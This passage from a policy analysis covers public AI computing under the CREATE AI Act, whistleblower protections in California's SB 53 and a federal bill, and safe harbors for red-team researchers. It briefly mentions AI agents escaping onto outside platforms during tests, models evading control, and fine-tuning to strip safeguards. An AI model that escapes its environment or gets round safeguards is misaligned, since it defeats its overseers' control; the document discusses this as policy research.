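These changes also affect how to interpret endorsements of the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy non-profit, endorsed the bill when it was introduced and welcomed the committee's vote. *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* (MacKenzie), the group's release, praises wider access but does not mention the lost share for safety. The group may consider the trade worthwhile. Still, anyone who cites support for "the CREATE AI Act" should say which text it refers to, especially if the support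 dates from 2024 or 2025.

### Who would get computing time, and from whom

Under the committee's text NSF would oversee NAIRR and could choose a non-governmental organisation to operate it. Researchers, educators and students could apply if they are based in the United States and belong to one of the following:

- a university or college
- a non-profit institution
- a federal agency or federally funded research centre
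- a small business that has already received federal funding
- a consortium of these, or another category that NSF and the White House science office approve.

The eligibility list suits both groups fairly well. A non-profit that builds open models and a non-profit that tests them could both qualify. The list leaves out some users that open-source AI advocates would want to include, such as volunteers with no institution and start-ups that have never had a federal grant. A drafter could admit volunteers by letting a university or non-profit sponsor them.

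The Act does not say how the operator should choose between applications. In the pilot, researchers apply through a central website, and NSF's description of the operations centre refers to company representatives who are "directly involved in the allocation and utilization of their respective resources". So a donor may have a say in who uses the resources it donates. This matters little for a project on crop diseases, but a donor might not want to approve a team that plans to look for faults in its own model. The bill could require donors to provide a block of computing time or model access and let the operator choose the users.

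The committee's text requires NSF to seek more in-kind donations, and this reliance on companies creates a different problem for each group. For open-source AI advocates, a programme that depends on large firms' donations is a weak alternative to those firms. Safety researchers can get access to closed models, but only on the developer's terms and for as long as the developer is willing. Universities may also become donors. Klosowski suggests that they lend spare computing time, provided they can give their own researchers priority and limit the kinds of outside work they accept. Some would probably refuse tests that involve malicious code.

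NSF could also charge fees, but it would have to offer a free tier. Users who needed more computing could buy it at a price based on cost. Paid access would help a well-funded laboratory more than a small non-profit, so the size of the free tier matters to both open-source and AI safety advocates.

Neither version of the bill requires users to publish their results or release their models. Open-source advocates have good reason to ask for such a rule, since the public would otherwise pay for models it cannot use. Safety advocates would not support a rule without exceptions, because a tester may find a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, and some models may be dangerous to release. A workable clause would make publication the default and let the operator grant a delay or an exemption if it publicly explains why.

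### What a thousand chips could do

How much any of this matters depends on how much computing power the programme has. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Suppose NAIRR had a thousand of them, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. This is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of their top speed. Together they perform:

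1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 operations a second

The cluster would need 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years, to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. This assumes that nobody else uses the cluster and that nothing breaks down.

Nvidia's newer B200 chip performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the same arithmetic. A thousand of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would shorten the time to about three and a half years, and perhaps to less than two if the developer did most of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. Finishing in 90 days would require about 14,000 B200s or 32,000 of the older chips. The law's definition starts at 10^26 operations, so the newest models from the largest companies probably take more.

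If NSF spent the pilot's entire $30 million budget on renting chips, it could pay for about a fifth of one run of 10^26 operations. A run that size would take one of the older chips about 69 million hours, which would cost $139 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

NAIRR would also have to divide its machines among many users. If 900 teams shared the thousand older chips equally, each would have slightly more than one chip running all year, or about 1.4 × 10^22 operations. That is about one seven-thousandth of the run in the law.

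A share of that size is still useful. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (its weights) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Take an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and retrain it on a billion tokens of new text, which is called fine-tuning:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

Thirty-two of the older chips would finish in about nine hours, and a team's yearly share would cover this about 30 times. Running a model on existing text takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so testers can ask a model a great many questions. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, can also record what happens inside the model as it answers.

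Memory is often the obstacle to using the largest open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so just loading it requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few university departments have that many to spare. A shared cluster of a thousand chips would have room for dozens of teams to each load a model of this size at the same time.

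If the operator gave developers of open models the whole cluster for a month, they could use its roughly 10^24 operations to train a 10-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 17 trillion tokens. The model would be far behind the frontier, but they could publish everything about it, including the data and the training code.

### Would public computing speed up dangerous AI?

Some safety advocates may worry that a public programme would add to the race for more powerful models. NAIRR is currently too small to train a frontier model, so it will not directly create another competitor for OpenAI or Anthropic.

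These calculations are less useful for judging dangerous uses that need little computing, such as fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. That usually takes far less data than the billion tokens in the example, and even the example costs only about $600 at $2 per chip-hour. A person with bad intentions could rent the chips commercially and would have little reason to apply to a federal programme through an institution, so NAIRR would add very little to this risk.

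The concern that research could make training cheaper is harder to dismiss. A university team might find a more efficient method on 32 chips and publish it, and a company could then use it on 100,000. Public computing could therefore speed up frontier development without training a frontier model. Safety research spreads the same way, so the net effect depends on which projects get computing time. This is the best argument for restoring the share that the committee removed.

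NAIRR could train a frontier model if the programme grew. The task force's $2.6 billion would pay for more than a dozen runs of 10^26 operations at the assumed rental price. Only the rules for allocating time would then prevent such training, and the committee's text does not limit how much a single project may use.

A drafter could add a limit with little political opposition. For example, the bill could require a separate safety review before any one project uses more than 10^25 operations. The thousand older chips would need almost ten months to perform that many, so hardly any academic or open-source project would come near the limit. Safety advocates would have a safeguard if the programme grew, and open-source AI advocates would have little reason to object as long as the limit applied only to NAIRR's own machines.

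## Protecting employees who report AI risks

Whistleblower protection needs very little money, unlike CalCompute and NAIRR, which legislators have been slow to fund. SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect in January 2026, and a stronger federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is before Congress. AI safety advocates campaigned for both measures. There is much less evidence that open-source AI advocates support these measures than that they support public computing.

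### The gap in existing law

Most American whistleblower law, including California's general statute (section 1102.5 of the Labor Code), protects people who report that their employer has broken the law. The California statute has no single federal equivalent. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal government employees may also report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but that protections for private employees generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. New York is an exception among the states because its law also protects people who report dangers that aren't illegal.

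In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) give an example of dangerous conduct that an employee might not be protected for reporting. A company's tests show that users who put some effort into getting around its new model's safeguards can get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds weak safeguards, misreports the results in public and releases the model. When Bullock and Arnold wrote, it was highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal, so the company could probably have fired an employee who told the government.

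Contracts also discouraged employees from speaking out. In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, even using public facts. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and risked losing nearly $2 million. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but the law did not stop other companies from writing similar ones.

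In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about confidentiality agreements and a gap in the law, since many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI about its agreements that year. In May 2025 he introduced the federal bill with two other Republicans and three Democrats. SB 53's sponsors made the same argument about confidentiality agreements, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

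### SB 53 and the federal bill compared

SB 53's rules are in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces. The table compares them with the text of U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

| Choice | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Frontier developers (more than 10^26 FLOP) | Anyone in business who pays people for work |
| People | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
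| Reportable matters | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | A breach of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could expose a state-of-the-art system to theft |
| Recipients | Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
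| Belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief |
| Contracts | No contract may prevent a protected report | No contract may waive the rights or force arbitration first |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees; no list of damages | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation including legal costs |

Any employee can report a breach of SB 53 under the older section 1102.5, but only "covered employees" can report a danger that breaks no law. The definition of a covered employee is unclear. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, it could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. Employees may therefore have to guess whether they are covered before making a report.

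*Reportable matters.* Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Bullock and Arnold's example would probably not qualify, because it involves only tens of millions of dollars in damage and a human might be directing the attack.

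The federal bill has no such number, but one weakness is that it protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger. If an employee went to the government the day after a bad test result, the employer could argue that there was no failure to report because managers had not yet had time to respond. Drafters could avoid this by protecting reports of the danger itself, as SB 53 does.

SB 53 covers broken safety commitments more broadly than the federal bill. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* criticizes the federal bill for leaving out breaches of a company's own safety protocols, such as OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, so breaking it violates the law and any employee can report it.

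Neither measure protects disclosures to the press or the public. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI on X of "gambling with our lives". Neither measure would protect a current employee who posted the same accusation.

Official channels are safer, but reports made through them may not lead to action. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken, and that no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks. It also doubts that the term "federal authority", which SB 53 does not define, includes members of Congress, whom the federal bill names.

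The two standards for what an employee must believe are nearly the same, and neither requires the employee to be right. SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly reports to directors. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports a sincere but thinly supported worry may therefore have no claim if their employer identifies them and retaliates.

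Both texts address the kind of agreement that OpenAI used. According to *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025), SB 53 still lets employers require arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case.

SB 53's burden of proof is fairly favorable to employees. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to the firing, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. A judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Luskin objects that the section never mentions back pay or compensatory damages, though LawAI expects a successful plaintiff to receive damages. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" frontier developer.

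### How contractors lost their protection

The version of SB 53 that first passed the Assembly's privacy committee protected contractors, but the final law does not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for the September hearing, lists the removal of contractors among the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

It is unclear what the sponsors got in return. The same document still lists two industry groups as opposed and three more as opposed unless the legislature amended the bill further, though some may not have updated their positions. In April 2025, when the bill contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute and covered all of a developer's employees, the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition. The removal may have been one of the concessions made for the transparency rules that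 Wiener added later.

LawAI notes that frontier companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. These contractors may be the first to see a dangerous result, but they cannot claim the law's protection if they report it. Their exclusion could also give a company a reason to assign them its most sensitive tests. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

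A drafter who wants to restore protection for contractors can copy the federal definition, which also covers "an independent contractor, including a former independent contractor." The amendment is short, but someone has to defend it in the last week of the legislative session.

### One case under both laws

Suppose a large frontier developer hires a biologist as an independent contractor for six months to test an unreleased model. The biologist finds that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon once a user gets around its safeguards. The developer publishes a report stating that its tests found no such ability, and releases the model. The biologist reports this to California's Attorney General, and the developer ends the contract with four months left.

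The company has probably violated SB 53, which prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but that would be hard to claim because the company had the test results. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

The biologist, however, has no claim for retaliation, because sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 protect only employees. LawAI thinks that a court might treat a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract as an employee, but six months is a weak basis for that argument. The ban on gagging contracts also covers only employees, so the company can threaten to enforce its confidentiality clause. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports from any member of the public, but a test result that has hurt nobody is not normally a "critical safety incident".

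A staff biologist on the safety team could have reported both the danger and the false statement, but an accountant at the company who noticed the contradiction could have reported only the false statement.

Under the federal bill, the biologist qualifies as a contractor. The biologist's report should focus on the danger, because the false statement counts only if it breaks a federal law, and SB 53 is a state law. Releasing the model after that test is probably a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The biologist would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If the contract paid $20,000 a month, the four lost months would come to $80,000, which the bill would double to $160,000 before interest and legal costs. The bill has no rule for calculating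 back pay on a fixed-term contract, so the company would contest the figure.

The result may change if the biologist works for a testing firm that the developer has hired. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work, but the developer pays only the firm. The firm could not punish the biologist, but the developer could argue that it is free to end the firm's contract.

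### Where the federal bill stands

The Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no later action, and only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored the bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led a companion bill in the House, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

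Its supporters have since tried two other routes. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, and still described the amendment as pending in August 2026. It can be cited as a federal protection only if the final defence act includes it.

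The other route is the broad House draft that would also establish NAIRR, the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, and it would also override state AI laws for three years.

Whistleblower groups had rejected that kind of bargain six months earlier. In Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), ten organisations and several individuals, including Kokotajlo, supported Grassley's bill but refused to accept the loss of state laws in exchange. They argued that a right to report violations is of little use once Congress has removed the laws in question. The biologist's case supports this argument, since only a state law makes the company's false statement clearly illegal. But the argument is weaker against a federal law that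 sets its own safety rules, and the House draft includes transparency rules and outside audits.

### Has anyone used SB 53's protections?

There is no confirmed case yet. The nearest candidate is a June 2026 lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes his claim as illegal firing. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that he sued in a California state court and says he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of the chatbot Grok.

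xAI was one of only two companies publicly known to meet SB 53's computing threshold in January 2026, so the law could apply. But it would matter when xAI fired him and whether his job made him a covered employee, and discriminatory bias is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The suit could rest on older law instead. It should not count as a use of SB 53 unless the complaint relies on section 1107.1.

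Other uses of SB 53's whistleblower protections may not be public, because the law exempts reports to the Attorney General from public-records requests. The Attorney General's first yearly summary, due by 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymous totals of reports by covered employees. It will leave out warnings that stayed inside a company.

### Objections and replies

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets, and a broad law could let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold reply that the federal bill protects only reports to officials or within the company. This limit addresses most of the concern, but it leaves employees who go to the press unprotected. SB 53 also requires state officials to strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report on. The federal bill has no similar rule for members of Congress, but drafters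 could add one without weakening employees' protections.

*Vague definitions* draw complaints from opposite sides. Employers can object that "substantial and specific danger" has no fixed meaning. Sayidali and colleagues answer that federal law has used the phrase for decades and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold add that it probably excludes highly speculative fears. SB 53's figures look more precise, but they are harder for an employee to apply, because nobody can calculate in advance whether a fault in a model would injure 40 people or 60. Luskin expects companies to exploit such qualifications in expensive lawsuits. The older phrase seems better, perhaps with SB 53's categories as examples of what always counts.

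It is fair to criticize SB 53 for duplicating existing law. Luskin notes that California courts already let employees sue over a firing that violates public policy, even if they don't meet SB 53's definitions. SB 53's remedies are in addition to those under "all other laws of this state", though Luskin doubts whether this phrase clearly includes law made by judges. But SB 53 also provides an anonymous reporting channel and a yearly notice of rights, which employees don't get from a right to sue after being fired. The federal bill duplicates less, because most states have no comparable protection for employees who report dangers that break no law.

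### What open-source advocates have said

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face praised CalCompute in writing, but no open-source AI advocates appear on the main public lists of support for whistleblower protection. There were none among the six organisations that the federal bill's sponsors named as endorsers in June 2025, which included Encode AI and the Center for AI Policy. There were also none among the 22 groups that signed a letter supporting the bill, which the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley announced, or on the last list of positions on SB 53.

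Some people who usually oppose AI regulation have reacted well to SB 53. Bullock and Arnold name Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy commentator Dean Ball. But these are an investor and a commentator, not open-source advocacy organisations, and Bullock and Arnold were writing in June 2025 about the narrower bill, before Wiener added the rules for large developers.

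In these records, safety advocates endorse whistleblower protection, while open-source AI advocates do not mention it. An open-source organisation may still have expressed support in a blog post or a consultation response. One dated statement from Mozilla or Hugging Face in favour of the federal bill would be enough to show that both groups support it. Until such a statement is found, it is more accurate to describe the protection as one that open-source advocates have little reason to oppose.

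Open-source advocates have little reason to oppose these whistleblower protections. The protections in the federal bill and California's SB 53 don't restrict what anyone may publish. The federal bill requires no paperwork, and SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to run an internal reporting channel. Protected reports could also give officials information about closed models, which outsiders cannot inspect.

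### Volunteers and open projects

SB 53 covers almost no open projects, because no volunteer group has anything close to the computing power to reach its threshold. But the law makes no exception for open weights, so a company that publishes a model trained above the threshold must give its employees the same protection as a closed developer.

The federal bill has no computing threshold, so a small non-profit that builds open models could not punish its paid staff or contractors for a protected report. The bill would not cover unpaid volunteers, because it counts an organization as their employer only if it pays "any compensation" for their work. A modest stipend would probably count as compensation. Free computing time might also count, but a court would have to decide.

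Double back pay and reinstatement make little sense for an unpaid contributor, who has no wages or job to restore. A project is more likely to retaliate by removing someone's right to change the code, banning them from its discussions or deleting their name from a paper. Volunteers also tend to need less help, since few have signed a confidentiality agreement and many can publish what they found, unless it is a flaw that would be dangerous to publish before anyone fixes it. LawAI notes that some whistleblower laws elsewhere cover volunteers. An American bill could do so by letting a court order a project to restore a contributor's access and withdraw any legal threat.

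The federal bill defines an "AI security vulnerability" as a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art system "by theft or other means". This definition matters to open-source advocates because publishing a model's weights lets everyone acquire it. A deliberate release is not a lapse in security on any ordinary reading, but an employee who opposed the release might reasonably believe it is, and the bill protects reports based on reasonable belief. Adding a sentence that says an intentional release of weights is not in itself a security vulnerability would remove the doubt. Employees could still report a specific danger in the released model, so safety advocates would lose very little.

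## Legal protection and access for outside researchers

Whistleblower laws protect people who work for an AI developer, but outside researchers need an account to test a closed model, and the developer can suspend it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), released in March 2024 alongside an open letter, asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts. Open-source and safety advocates both have reasons to support this request, but they disagree about what should happen when a researcher needs to examine the model itself.

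### What company policies showed in 2024

The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney banned much of the testing that had already exposed flaws, including bypassing a model's safeguards to see what it would produce. If a researcher broke the terms, the company could close their account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal, and could in principle sue.

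To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over research in the public interest, Midjourney most often. The authors withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or refund, which soon cost hundreds of dollars. Opening new accounts was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

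Some companies ran access programmes for researchers but chose the participants themselves. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and applicants without such contacts sometimes received no reply.

Longpre and colleagues also compared the published policies of seven companies, the six above and Cohere:

| Did the company offer this? | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
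| A legal safe harbor covering more than security research | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| A detailed account of how it enforces its usage rules | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| A reason when it blocks a user's request | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| An appeal against enforcement | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Access to more than the model's final output | 1 | 1 | 5 |

OpenAI added one of the four partial safe harbors after reading an early draft of the paper. It extended its policy to cover "academic model safety research," but the authors still found the scope unclear.

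The comparison is good evidence that researchers were taking a risk. The evidence on how much research this risk prevented is weaker, because it comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They had gone ahead with such work, so the conversations left out anyone the rules had deterred. The paper also acknowledges that OpenAI often did not enforce its rules.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. They mainly compared outside AI researchers with people who look for security holes in ordinary software. Those security researchers already had company safe harbors, established customs for reporting flaws and a Justice Department policy against prosecuting them.

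### Three separate requests

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to people who write in a language its developer rarely tests. A legal safe harbor would stop the developer from suing over the test, but the developer could still close the researcher's account halfway through unless it also offered a technical safe harbor. Even then, the researcher might be unable to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it without access to parts of the system that ordinary users cannot see.

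Advocates often run these requests together under the heading of "researcher access", but they require different wording:

| Choice | Legal safe harbor | Technical safe harbor | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as good faith | Testing meant to find or fix flaws, designed to avoid harm | The same, and the tests match a plan filed in advance | Expertise and independence matter more than motive |
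| Who decides | A court, or the company itself | A university or non-profit beforehand, or an independent reviewer on appeal | The developer, or a body that accredits evaluators |
| Disclosure | Tell the developer first, then publish after a set period | The same, through the system that holds the plan | A contract; often a public summary and a confidential full report |
| Still forbidden | Crimes, extortion, invading privacy | Tests outside the plan; publishing without notice | Copying or revealing confidential material |

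Company policies often follow the Justice Department's 2022 definition of good-faith research, which covers testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. Longpre and colleagues extend it to any model behaviour that the company's rules normally forbid. IBM's 2025 safe harbor policy adds the company to the list of those protected, asking researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". An accurate report of an embarrassing flaw could harm IBM, so a drafter should leave the company out or specify damage to its systems and data.

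In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The authors' most important condition was removing that discretion, since a company could otherwise withdraw its promise from anyone whose findings were awkward for it. Under their proposal, researchers would have to justify their conduct in court if a company sued. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), has a security research standard called *Safe Harbor*. Under that standard, both sides should consult common best practice if they disagree, but it doesn't specify who decides if they still disagree.

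Courts are too slow to help a researcher whose account is closed in the middle of a study. Longpre and colleagues therefore outline a registration system. The researcher files a plan that lists the people involved, the sensitive topics and the dates. If the company later flags the account and finds no plan, it can suspend the account. If there is a plan, the company checks whether a recognised institution stands behind the work, whether the tests fit the plan and whether the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. If the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account, but it must explain why to the institution or the researcher's supervisor. The researcher can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within about 30 days.

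*Disclosure.* Security researchers are usually expected to tell a company about a flaw and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. A law should limit the wait, or a company could postpone publication indefinitely. With an open-weight model, waiting may protect few users because the developer cannot fix the copies they already have. Some findings would still be dangerous to publish in detail.

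A developer can promise not to sue researchers, but it cannot exempt them from criminal law. Producing certain kinds of images is a crime in some places, even as part of a test, so only a government can protect researchers who test models for this. A developer also cannot authorise tests that affect someone else's computers. This limit has become more important as AI agents have escaped onto outside platforms during tests.

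### Would a safe harbor protect misuse?

A developer could reasonably object that malicious users would call themselves researchers to get legal protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, regardless of what they call themselves. Anyone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules loses it and can be sued as before.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. This is too strong, since a published technique can reach people who would never have found it themselves, possibly before the developer has a fix. The longer paper is more cautious and calls for more empirical study of the trade-off.

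The reply also works less well for a technical safe harbor, because suspending an account can stop an attack in progress, while a lawsuit comes only afterward. If a developer had to leave a suspicious account open during an investigation, someone seeking help with a weapon could use that time to get it. The registration system mostly addresses this problem, because the developer can suspend an unregistered account immediately and a registered one if it gives reasons. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, a law could require an institution to approve each project in advance. Longpre and colleagues already propose holding approving institutions responsible for any misuse of the access they grant.

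### From voluntary promise to law

The letter asked for voluntary promises. ARVA, which supported it, hoped companies would learn from these promises how to handle reports of harm and would then make deeper changes. Klyman and colleagues were less optimistic by June 2024. Several companies had told them they would not change their policies until the government required it.

The first attempt to change the law concerned copyright. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption* (2024), Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI, including the right to share methods and findings.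 Supporters wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" research more generally. They included Senator Mark Warner, the Justice Department's computer crime section and NTIA, which the Copyright Office must consult.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the Register, Shira Perlmutter, attributed the harms described to companies' control of their own platforms, not to Section 1201. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. Her reasoning is hard to fault, because researchers mainly feared losing their accounts, and a copyright exemption would not have prevented that.

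The refusal did help researchers in one way. The Hacking Policy Council, which works on security research law, had asked the Office to confirm that these research techniques do not violate Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the final rule confirmed this. That should discourage lawsuits under Section 1201, though judges don't have to follow the Office's view. In the same rulemaking, the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) found no opposition to renewing the existing exemption for good-faith *security* research.

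The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round on 9 June 2026, with petitions due by 24 August. A new petition for an AI research exemption would have to overcome Perlmutter's objection by identifying a test that Section 1201 itself prevents. Even a successful petition would leave researchers exposed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows companies to sue people who use a computer without authorisation or beyond what it allows. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against criminal charges for good-faith security research doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

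Klyman and colleagues suggested two ways for Congress to act. It could extend the safe harbor in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on social media research that, as written, probably excluded AI platforms. It could also use the yearly defence bill to expand a Defense Department bug bounty to cover "unsafe model behaviors" as well as security flaws. Their draft would have required the department's contracts to allow for participation in the bounty. A contract clause is a promising tool because it binds only companies that want to sell to the government. But the draft made the expansion subject to available appropriations, the kind of condition that stalled CalCompute.

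Later work focused on how to report flaws in AI systems. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence held a workshop on this in October 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that many speakers wanted stronger legal and technical protection for outside researchers. Software security already had the reporting systems and rewards that AI lacked. Without an agreed way to report problems, a researcher may not know whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing or how much detail to include.

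In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt. It covers some research that older policies left out. CyberScoop reports that it is meant for people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as conventional security flaws. Adoption is voluntary, so the launch does not show that any particular developer has accepted the standard. OpenAI's general disclosure policy welcomes good-faith hackers but asks for "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". A researcher with a different kind of finding has to check whether the company's more detailed rules cover it.

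No enacted American law appears to give AI safety researchers a general safe harbor. Certification under California's SB 813 does not by itself protect a researcher who tests a model uninvited. The term "safe harbor" can also mean that a *developer* avoids liability after passing an assessment, so precedents that use the term may not protect researchers. The nearest example of a law that requires access is the EU's Digital Services Act. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* notes that the act obliges very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers data.

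### Auditors and the evaluation clearinghouse

Safe harbors protect people who test a product from the outside, but they do not give them access to information about how a company trained a model, whether it left out bad test results, or what it does with unreleased models. Proposals in 2026 would address this by giving selected auditors access to confidential material.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for outside access. Auditors would receive access in proportion to the scope of the audit. This access could include the model's internals, training processes, records of computing use and management decisions, and interviews with staff. Some material would be available only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, founded an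 institute called AVERI to promote such audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026).

The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The paper recommends level 1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, for frontier AI generally. It calls for the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would mean more confidential access and a review of the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

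Evaluators usually get confidential access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Even the federal testing body CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, relies on voluntary agreements with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, says external evaluators can help confirm that a company's tests measure the right things. Such checks are useful, but they start from the company's questions, and independent researchers may want to investigate others.

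The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditing firms and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system but would not choose their auditors, so an auditor would have less reason to please a developer in the hope of being hired again. However, participation is optional, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out.

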